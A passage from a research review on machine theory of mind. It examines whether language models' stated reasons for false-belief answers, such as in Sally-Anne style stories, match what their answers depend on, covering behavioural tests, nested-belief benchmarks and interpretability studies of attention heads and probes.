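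Claude's explanation gets Adu's belief wrong, but the evidence suggests it may still be a fair account of how Claude reached its answer. Neither the explanation nor the answer takes into account what Adu can see when he returns. A reader who took the explanation literally would have correctly predicted that Claude would say "chest".

The wording of the stories may also have contributed to the failures. Both stories that the models struggled with end with "He doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away", which a model could reasonably take as a hint that Adu is mistaken. The sentence can't be the whole explanation, because the story about the telephone call also ends with it and the models handled that one well. The researchers suggest instead that the models failed because the two difficult stories require picturing the scene. Testing the models on the stories without the sentence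 would show whether it contributed.

The same paper reprints earlier results for a reworded set of object-moving stories. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 predicted 96% to 100% of false beliefs correctly, but only 36% to 49% of true ones. GPT-4o predicted 38.5% of false beliefs and 80.5% of true ones correctly. The false-belief scores alone would wrongly suggest that the two reasoning models could do the task almost perfectly.

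### From a stated belief to a predicted action

If a model uses Sally's beliefs to predict her actions, its answers about the two should be consistent. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SimpleToM* with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable.

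| Model | Awareness | Action | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-5 mispredicted the character's action in 35.6% of stories but got the awareness question wrong in only 1.5%. In at least 34% of stories, it correctly said that the character didn't know something but then predicted an action that made sense only if the character did. Anyone who used its answer "Mary doesn't know about the mould" to predict its next answer would often have been wrong.

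Reminding a model of its own answer about awareness raised accuracy on questions about actions from 49.5% to 82.8% for GPT-4o and from 67.0% to 96.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is another reason to use fresh sessions, because a model that has just stated a belief may use it in the next answer when it otherwise wouldn't have.

The character in every SimpleToM story is unaware, so a model could score well on the awareness question by always answering "no". The high awareness scores may overstate how well models work out what each character knows. Adding matched stories in which Mary has already opened the can would show whether the models change both answers when she knows about the mould.

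GPT-4o's written reasoning sometimes showed where the model had gone wrong. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, and its reasoning described what the neighbour would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake. This faulty reasoning matched the wrong prediction, so a reader could have used it to predict similar mistakes.

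In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o could infer a character's beliefs from his actions. The character, Jason, stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has beliefs about what each contains and may dislike one of the fruits. They gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations of beliefs, likes and actual contents, and asked which container Jason would open.

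If Jason dislikes apples and still walks to the basket, the sensible explanation is that he thought the box contained only apples. The researchers asked GPT-4o to explain actions like this, then checked whether it would predict the same action from the beliefs and desires it had inferred. They accepted any explanation that passed this check, even one that no person would give. GPT-4o's explanations and predictions fell short of the near-perfect agreement they were looking for.

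The model also did poorly when the problem was moved to a film festival, where a film starting in 5 minutes replaced the nearby box and one starting in 90 minutes replaced the distant basket. The logic was the same, but the model's predictions in the two settings had a correlation of only 0.48. The correlation was much higher for its inferences about beliefs (0.78) than for its inferences about desires (0.18).

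Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's predictions and explanations are unrelated. Their test doesn't establish this, because predictions and explanations can fall well short of perfect agreement and still be related. They also tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the result is weak evidence about current models. The method is still useful because it could detect when a model gives a sensible reason for Sally's search but wouldn't predict that search from the reason.

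None of these studies combines all the parts of the test, and no other study seems to. Ullman tested changes to the story without asking for explanations, as did Kouwenhoven and Trott and their colleagues. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* graded the explanations but didn't use them to predict how the models would answer other versions of the same story. Mayne and colleagues used explanations to predict later answers, but not with false-belief stories.

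### When a model gets every answer right

The test becomes less informative as models improve. If a model answers every version of Sally's story correctly, an observer who knows that the model is good can predict all its answers without reading its explanation. The explanation then can't improve the observer's predictions, however accurate it is.

If a model responds correctly to the window, the true report and the lie, and its answers stay the same with the new names, that is good evidence that its predictions depend on what Sally saw and heard. Its explanation is then broadly right about what the answers depend on. But anybody could have written the same explanation without knowing anything about the model, so we still wouldn't know whether the model had any special information about how it reached its answers.

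Researchers can partly avoid the ceiling by using stories where sensible people would disagree. Suppose Anne, who often plays tricks, tells Sally that the marble is in the drawer, but Sally thinks she heard the lid of the box close. One model might answer "drawer" because Sally trusts her friend, and another might answer "box" because she trusts her own ears. An observer who reads these explanations would expect the two models to respond differently if Anne were more honest or the noise were fainter. The observer couldn't predict this just by assuming that the models are good at the task.

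Another option is to measure probabilities instead of final answers, as Ullman did. If Sally looks through a dirty window, a model might still answer "basket", but the probability it assigns to that answer might fall from 99% to 70%. A good explanation should help an observer predict which changes to the story will lower the probability. This method only works with models whose developers let researchers see the probabilities.

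Using weaker models would also leave more errors to predict, but it would be risky to assume that stronger models explain themselves in the same way, because OLMo 2 models of different sizes behaved differently. With "goes to get", the 7-billion-parameter model hardly ever named the old location, while the 32-billion-parameter model usually named it when the owner had missed the move.

### Whether both could come from human text

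Suppose a model passes the whole test by explaining that Sally did not see the marble moved and changing its answer when the story is edited so that she did. Someone could object that the model learned both the answers and the explanation from human writing, which often describes people who miss an event, hold outdated beliefs as a result, and have those beliefs explained by others in this way. One part of the model might produce the answer and another the explanation, with no connection between them except that both were trained on the same text.

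Trott and colleagues' results make this more plausible. Models trained only to predict text were somewhat sensitive to what a character had seen, and also picked up the human bias about "thinks". If a model can learn from text how people's beliefs depend on what they see, it can certainly learn the usual explanation the same way.

The agreement could arise the way the objection describes, and the explanation could still be true. If the answer depends on what Sally saw, "she did not see it moved" correctly describes that dependence, whether or not the same process produced both the explanation and the answer. A reader who only wants to predict the model's answers doesn't need to know how it learned to explain them. But the agreement doesn't show that the model observed its own reasoning and reported it.

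To support the stronger conclusion, researchers need cases in which human text suggests one reason and the model's answers depend on another. For example, a model might give the old location only when the question contains the word "thinks". If it reports this without being prompted, it is very unlikely to have copied the explanation from ordinary accounts of Sally's search. Researchers could also train a model to follow an arbitrary rule, for example that characters in red coats always look in the drawer, without stating the rule in the training stories. Plunkett and colleagues similarly trained models to have random preferences between flats, and the models could report those preferences fairly accurately. Nobody seems to have tried this with predictions about beliefs.

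### Whether people would pass

In Trott and colleagues' data, people also got about 17% of ordinary true- and false-belief passages wrong. Ullman expected the altered stories to be easy for anyone with a theory of mind, but neither he nor the researchers who rewrote them for newer models tested them on people. Some of the "right" answers are debatable. For example, Adu might well walk towards the chest before noticing the flower on the suitcase.

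Hu and colleagues raise a related concern, that stories designed to trip models up may test general reasoning more than the ability to understand other minds. If a model doesn't realise that people can see what's inside a transparent bag, this alone doesn't show that it can't track beliefs, just as it wouldn't for a person who had read the story carelessly.

This is a good reason to have people answer every altered story first and to drop the stories where their answers differ. But it doesn't excuse a misleading explanation, because the test compares a model's answers with its own stated reason rather than with human performance. If an adult said that Sally would look in the basket because she did not see the move, but gave the same answer after reading that she had watched it, we would doubt the adult's explanation too.

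## What happens inside models when they answer false-belief questions

Changing Sally's story shows which facts a model's answer depends on, but different computations could depend on the same facts. Researchers can look for the computation itself in open-weight models, because anyone can download these models and read or alter the numbers inside them.

### Copying activity from one story to another

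A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which it revises over dozens of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information from earlier words to later ones. The numbers for the last word of the question have to contain whatever the model needs to start its answer.

To find out what a head contributes, researchers use a pair of matched stories:

1. They run the model on a story in which Sally misses the move, and save the head's output at the last word.
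2. They run it on a story in which Sally watches the move, and it answers "box".
3. They run the second story again, but replace the head's output with the saved one.
4. They measure whether the model now favours "basket" more than before.

If copying an attention head's saved output from one story into another changes the model's answer, that output contained something that affects the answer. That could be just the word "basket", so researchers also use pairs of stories with the same right answer. Suppose that in the first story Sally doesn't see the marble being moved from the basket to the box, and in the second she watches it being moved from the box to the basket. The right answer to both is "basket", so copying that word would change nothing. But if the head carries the information that Sally's belief is out of date, copying its output from the first story into the second should push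 the model towards the marble's old location in the second story, the box. That answer is wrong for both stories, so the model can't have copied it from either.

A simpler method, called probing, only reads the activity. Researchers train a small classifier, the probe, to predict from the model's activity what a character believes. If it succeeds, the activity contains that information, but the model may not be using it. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) gives an example using the text "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In one model, a probe used the activity at a colour word to classify the colour perfectly as part of Anna's belief or of reality. Yet when the researchers edited the part of that activity that controlled answers about Anna's belief, answers about reality changed almost as much. To switch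 the model's answer from one colour to the other, they had to edit its activity at the end of the question.

### Outdated beliefs, photographs and variables

In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) copied the output of each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct between matched stories. In one story, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives away before Bob moves it to Juniper Lane. In the matched version, she watches Bob move the truck before she leaves. The model has to say where Alice would go to find it.

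They also wrote versions that don't involve belief. In one, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after it is moved, and the question is where the truck appears in the photograph. In another, a short Python program makes a list and then changes one item. If the program first copied the list, the copy keeps the old item, but if it only gave the list a second name, looking up the item by that name gives the new one.

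Two largely different groups of heads affected the answers about Alice. Heads in layers 29 to 35, out of 48, mostly responded to whether her belief was out of date. Heads in layers 36 to 46 mostly retrieved the answer. When two stories differed in both the state of her belief and the right answer, adding the two patterns of effects predicted the combined pattern with a correlation of 0.98. A second model, Gemma-2-27B, showed a similar division.

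Mostly the same heads detected outdated photographs and copied lists in code. Across all heads, the pattern of effects for outdated beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and at 0.90 with the pattern for code.

The same heads could still be doing different things in each task. To check, Sahin and colleagues took 22 of the heads that respond to outdated beliefs and measured how their activity differed between outdated and up-to-date photographs. They then added that difference while the model read stories about beliefs. It shifted the model's preference towards the wrong answer by 23.2 logits more than a random edit of the same size did. The difference taken from the belief stories themselves produced a shift of 20.9, and the one from code produced 15.6. (Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. A shift of one logit between two answers multiplies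 the odds by about 2.7.)

These are average shifts in preference, and even a large one may not change the answer. In another experiment, removing the overall difference between false-belief and true-belief stories from the model's activity after layer 41 shifted its preference on false-belief stories by 13.5 logits on average. Yet accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 94.2%, about as much as with a random edit. Adding the difference to true-belief stories lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 64.4%, while accuracy under three control edits ranged from 78% to 98%. The signal clearly influences the answer, but the model's answers about false beliefs don't seem to depend on it alone.

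In the stories, the outdated location was always mentioned first, so the heads might have been tracking position. The researchers checked this with code, where they could vary position independently. In one experiment, the heads' activity corresponded much more closely to whether the list was a copy (0.85) than to any measure of position (0.21 at most). Another experiment gave less clear results, but copying the heads' output between programs still shifted the answer when the right item was at the same position in both.

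### Does a photograph mechanism fit "she did not see it"?

A model that treats Sally's belief like an old photograph could still truthfully explain its answer by what she saw, even though a photograph has no mind. Sally will look in the basket because she did not see the marble moved, just as the photograph shows the truck on Elm Avenue because someone took the picture before the truck moved. Both explanations give the reason a record of the world lacks the latest change.

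A general mechanism for outdated records could depend on exactly the fact given in the justification. If the signal activates because Sally missed the move, "she did not see it moved" correctly describes what the answer depends on, whether or not the model has a special concept of mind. A longer justification about how beliefs guide people's actions would come closer to implying that the model has such a concept, which these results don't support.

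The human brain may well handle false beliefs in a more specialised way than the model does. One region, the right temporoparietal junction, responds more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about false photographs. Sahin and colleagues found no equivalent in the model, though they note that their method could have missed parts specific to belief.

The difference would matter in stories where Sally does things that a photograph can't, such as guessing what happened when she hears the lid of the box close, or believing a lie Anne tells her. The researchers haven't tested stories in which a character's belief changes more than once, such as when someone sees an object moved and is later told, wrongly, that it is still in the old place. Their stories also had only two possible answers, so the signal may direct the model to what Alice believes, or it may just favour the older of two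 options. Anne's lie about the drawer would help to distinguish these explanations, because the drawer is neither of the two options.

It is also unclear what activates the signal. In the truck story, the rule that an absent character expects the old location gives the right answer in both versions. In another of the three stories, Alice dyes her hair violet and either avoids her friend Jennifer or phones to tell her. Jennifer is absent in both versions, so the equivalent rule would fail when Alice phones. She doesn't see the new colour in either version, so a signal that distinguishes them must respond to more than what she sees. But the main results average all three stories, so they don't show how much each one contributed.

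### Looking up who saw what

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced more of the steps between the story and the answer. In their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model then has to say what one of them believes a container holds. Their main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which answers in roughly four steps:

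1. It marks Bob, the bottle and the beer as the first character, object and drink, and Carla, the cup and the coffee as the second.
2. At the word "beer", it stores the marks for Bob and the bottle alongside the mark for "first drink".
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, their marks reach the end of the prompt. Attention heads there look back for the drink stored with the same marks, and retrieve "first drink".
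4. Other heads use "first drink" to look back again and retrieve the word "beer".

The researchers call each of these retrievals a lookback. Programmers do something similar when they store the address of a piece of data and fetch the data only when they need it.

The best evidence for the two separate retrievals comes from copying activity between two stories. In one story the right answer was "coffee", the second drink, and in the other it was "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the activity at the end of the tea story's prompt into the coffee story. When they copied it from after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which was the first drink in the coffee story but the right answer to neither story. At that stage, the copied activity evidently represented "first drink" and not yet a particular word.

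None of this involves what anyone saw, so the researchers added sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" and found a third lookback. The model creates a mark for this sentence and later uses it to retrieve information about Carla. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from a story where one character could observe the other into a story where he couldn't, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. They aren't sure exactly what the model retrieves, but think it is probably the mark for the observed character.

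This is direct evidence that whether a character can see something can be a step in how a model answers, but it doesn't fully explain Sally's case. The prompt told the model that characters form beliefs only from what they do themselves or can observe, so the model may have been following that instruction. Also, a character who couldn't observe the other only lacked knowledge, while Sally has a false belief. Prakash and colleagues repeated some of the tests on BigToM, which does include false beliefs, and found similar marks at similar layers, though they describe that evidence as preliminary.

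Steele and colleagues gave their models no such rule. In one of their stories, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, the models changed their answer about her belief in about 99% of cases. But when a story stated what a character believed, adding a sentence about what the character saw left 95% to 100% of answers unchanged.

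The same justification could therefore be faithful for one story and unfaithful for another. If the model had to work out Carol's belief, "She did not see Ben paint it" describes what the answer depended on. If the story had already said that Carol believed the cup was blue, the justification could still be true, but the model would probably have given the same answer without information about what she saw. Even in the faithful case, the model might only be matching "sees Anna" to the colour Anna used, which is much simpler than working out what Carol knows.

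### Belief signals that change with the wording

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) used probes to test how stable a model's representation of a belief is. They studied 12 models from the older Llama-2 and Pythia families. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while Noor either watches or doesn't. They used one probe to predict from the model's activity whether the pitcher contained almond milk, and another to predict whether Noor believed it did.

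The probes identified the true state of the world with 95% accuracy even in the smallest model. They were less accurate for Noor's belief, reaching at best about 80% in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 60% in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. Fine-tuning, such as training to follow instructions, raised accuracy for Noor's belief by up to 29 percentage points in smaller models. When the researchers shuffled the correct labels before training the probes, accuracy fell to chance, so the probes weren't succeeding just because they had many parameters.

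The researchers then altered the prompt in four ways that didn't change what Noor believed at the end. They specified that the statement was about the end of the story, stated what Noor believed at the start, added ten random tokens (words or pieces of words), or added a statement from an unrelated story. They had expected the first two changes to help and the last two to hurt. They found that even changes neutral in meaning could make the character's belief harder to read. According to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the representation of reality stayed fairly stable.

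A lower probe score doesn't necessarily mean the model answers worse, because it might still use information that a simple probe can't detect. But the result is another reason to check justifications against edits that shouldn't change the answer.

Bortoletto and colleagues also corrected some wrong answers by adding the average difference in activity between right and wrong answers. These edits show that this activity can push a model to a right answer, but not that the model relies on that activity when it answers correctly without the edit.

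### Questions that name more beliefs than they test

A model can sometimes answer a nested question, such as "where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?", without keeping four perspectives apart. If all four people watched the cake's last move together, that move alone gives the answer, so nested questions may be easier than they seem. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked how often this happens in published tests.

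The method splits the question into parts (what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on) and finds the latest event that settles each part. The number of different events is the question's effective order. The question in the cake example names four beliefs but has an effective order of one. The table gives the results for the most deeply nested questions in three sets.

| Set of questions | Beliefs named | Average effective order | Questions needing a separate event for each belief |
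|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

For 85% of Hi-ToM's questions with four nested beliefs, the right answer matched either the object's real location or the answer to a shorter version of the question. This helps explain why Zhong and colleagues' rule, which considers only the outermost character, worked so well on that set.

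You et al. wrote a new set, HOPTOM, in which every belief in the main questions depends on a different event. They asked four recent models to answer directly, without extended thinking.

| Model | One belief | Four nested beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 17.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 14.5% |

Questions about one belief have the same form as the question about Sally, but these stories are much more complicated, with secret observers, lies and honest mistakes. Twenty people who couldn't reread the stories got 58% of the one-belief questions right and 7% of the four-belief questions. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy on the written narratives, including easier control questions, rose from 34% to 92% when the researchers offered seven answer options. Its low scores without those options may therefore be a poor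 measure of how well it follows beliefs.

The researchers tested which parts of a story two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, used to answer the questions. They blocked the question and answer from drawing directly on one paragraph at a time, and measured how far the probability of the model's original answer fell. When that answer was right, blocking the paragraph with the deciding event typically divided the answer's probability by about 180,000 for Qwen and 18 million for Gemma. Blocking random paragraphs made almost no difference.

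The models often answered wrongly because they relied on the wrong paragraph. With four nested beliefs, 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen's were correct answers to a shorter question, such as what Amy thinks Ben thinks. Across all errors of this type, hiding the paragraph that settled the shorter question usually had the largest effect, while hiding the paragraph that settled the full question had little effect.

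The models clearly depended on the relevant paragraph, but that paragraph normally also names the correct location. In Sally's story, the deciding event is Sally putting the marble in the basket. Hiding the sentence that describes this event would make "basket" less likely even for a model that used the rule of choosing the old location when a character is absent. To test the usual justification, researchers would need to hide the sentence that says Sally was away. They could then compare the result with hiding another sentence of similar length that also doesn't name a container.

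### Answers computed from a written record

You and colleagues also built a system, HOPTRACE, whose explanation produces its answer by design. A language model reads the story once and lists the events, whose beliefs each event changed, and who knew that others had seen it. An ordinary computer program then answers questions from the list. Sally's story would become something like this:

| Event | Location | Whose belief it sets | Who knows about it |
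|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basket | Sally and Anne | Sally and Anne, who are together |
| 2 | Box | Anne | Anne |

When asked where Sally thinks the marble is, the program searches backwards from the latest event. It skips event 2 because that event didn't change Sally's belief, then stops at event 1 and answers "basket". It also reports which event it used. If someone added Sally to event 2, the program would answer "box". No separate test is needed to find out whether its answer depends on the record.

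For nested questions, the program reports an event for each part of the question, but only the event for the complete question determines the answer. The program looks up the others independently, so they are accurate but don't affect the answer.

On the main questions about written narratives, HOPTRACE averaged 76.6% with the same four models, compared with about 55% for step-by-step prompting and two more elaborate methods. Many of its remaining errors came from the language model's list. On a sample of 90 questions, replacing that list with a correct one raised accuracy from 73.1% to 100%. The program's report therefore faithfully explains how it used the list, even when the list is wrong, but it doesn't explain why the language model left Sally out of event 2. The model might have worked out what she could see or used a shortcut about people who leave rooms.

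When You et al. had the language models, rather than the separate program, apply the same rules to the records, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did nearly as well as before. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell to 29.2% and Gemini 3 Flash's to 34.4%, even with good records and clear rules.

### Comparing the mechanism with the model's own reason

The studies that looked inside models examined direct answers from open-weight models. None of them compared a model's written justification for its answer with the mechanism found inside the model.

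Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, come closest to this comparison. They gave a small Qwen model an object's colour and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna, and red and brown things to Ben. One edit changed the colour the model reported every time, but never changed the recipient it named. Another changed the recipient every time and the reported colour in 32% of cases. The separation was weaker in a second model, where the colour edit also changed the recipient 49% of the time. They connect this to research on unfaithful reasoning, since a model could apparently report one thing while using another. But naming a colour is much simpler than explaining a prediction, and the test didn't involve false beliefs.

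A fuller experiment could begin with stories in which Sally watches the move. Researchers would add the signal for an outdated belief at the end of the question, keep the cases in which the model's answer changed to "basket", and ask the model why it gave that answer. The model might write that Sally did not see the move, although the story says she did. That alone wouldn't show that the reason came from the signal, because the model can also generate a reason to fit the answer it has already written. The researchers would therefore need a comparison in which they leave the model's activity unchanged and replace its answer with "basket", much as Johansson and colleagues handed people the photograph they hadn't chosen. The percentages below are invented.

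| What the researchers do | Answer shown | Reasons saying Sally missed the move, if they depend only on the answer | Reasons saying Sally missed the move, if they also depend on the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Box | 1% | 1% |
| Write "basket" as the answer | Basket | 40% | 40% |
| Add the signal, so that the model answers "basket" | Basket | 40% | 85% |

If the last two rows matched, the justification would reveal nothing about the signal that a reader couldn't guess from the answer. If adding the signal made this reason much more common, the prediction and the justification would share at least one cause. Comparing the result with random edits of the same size would show whether the difference came from the signal or from disturbing the model.

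The researchers should also change the model's answer through something unrelated to what Sally saw, such as the internal edit that Kouwenhoven and colleagues used to imitate the word "thinks". If the model's justification were still that Sally did not see the move, it would be the same for two different causes and wrong for at least one of them.

The main practical difficulty is getting enough answers to change. When Sahin and colleagues added their signal after layer 41 in true-belief stories, the model chose the other location only 31% of the time, and stronger edits often made it name neither location. Editing several layers at once might work better. Otherwise, researchers would have to study the minority of stories where the edit succeeds, which might be the ones the model was least sure about before the edit.
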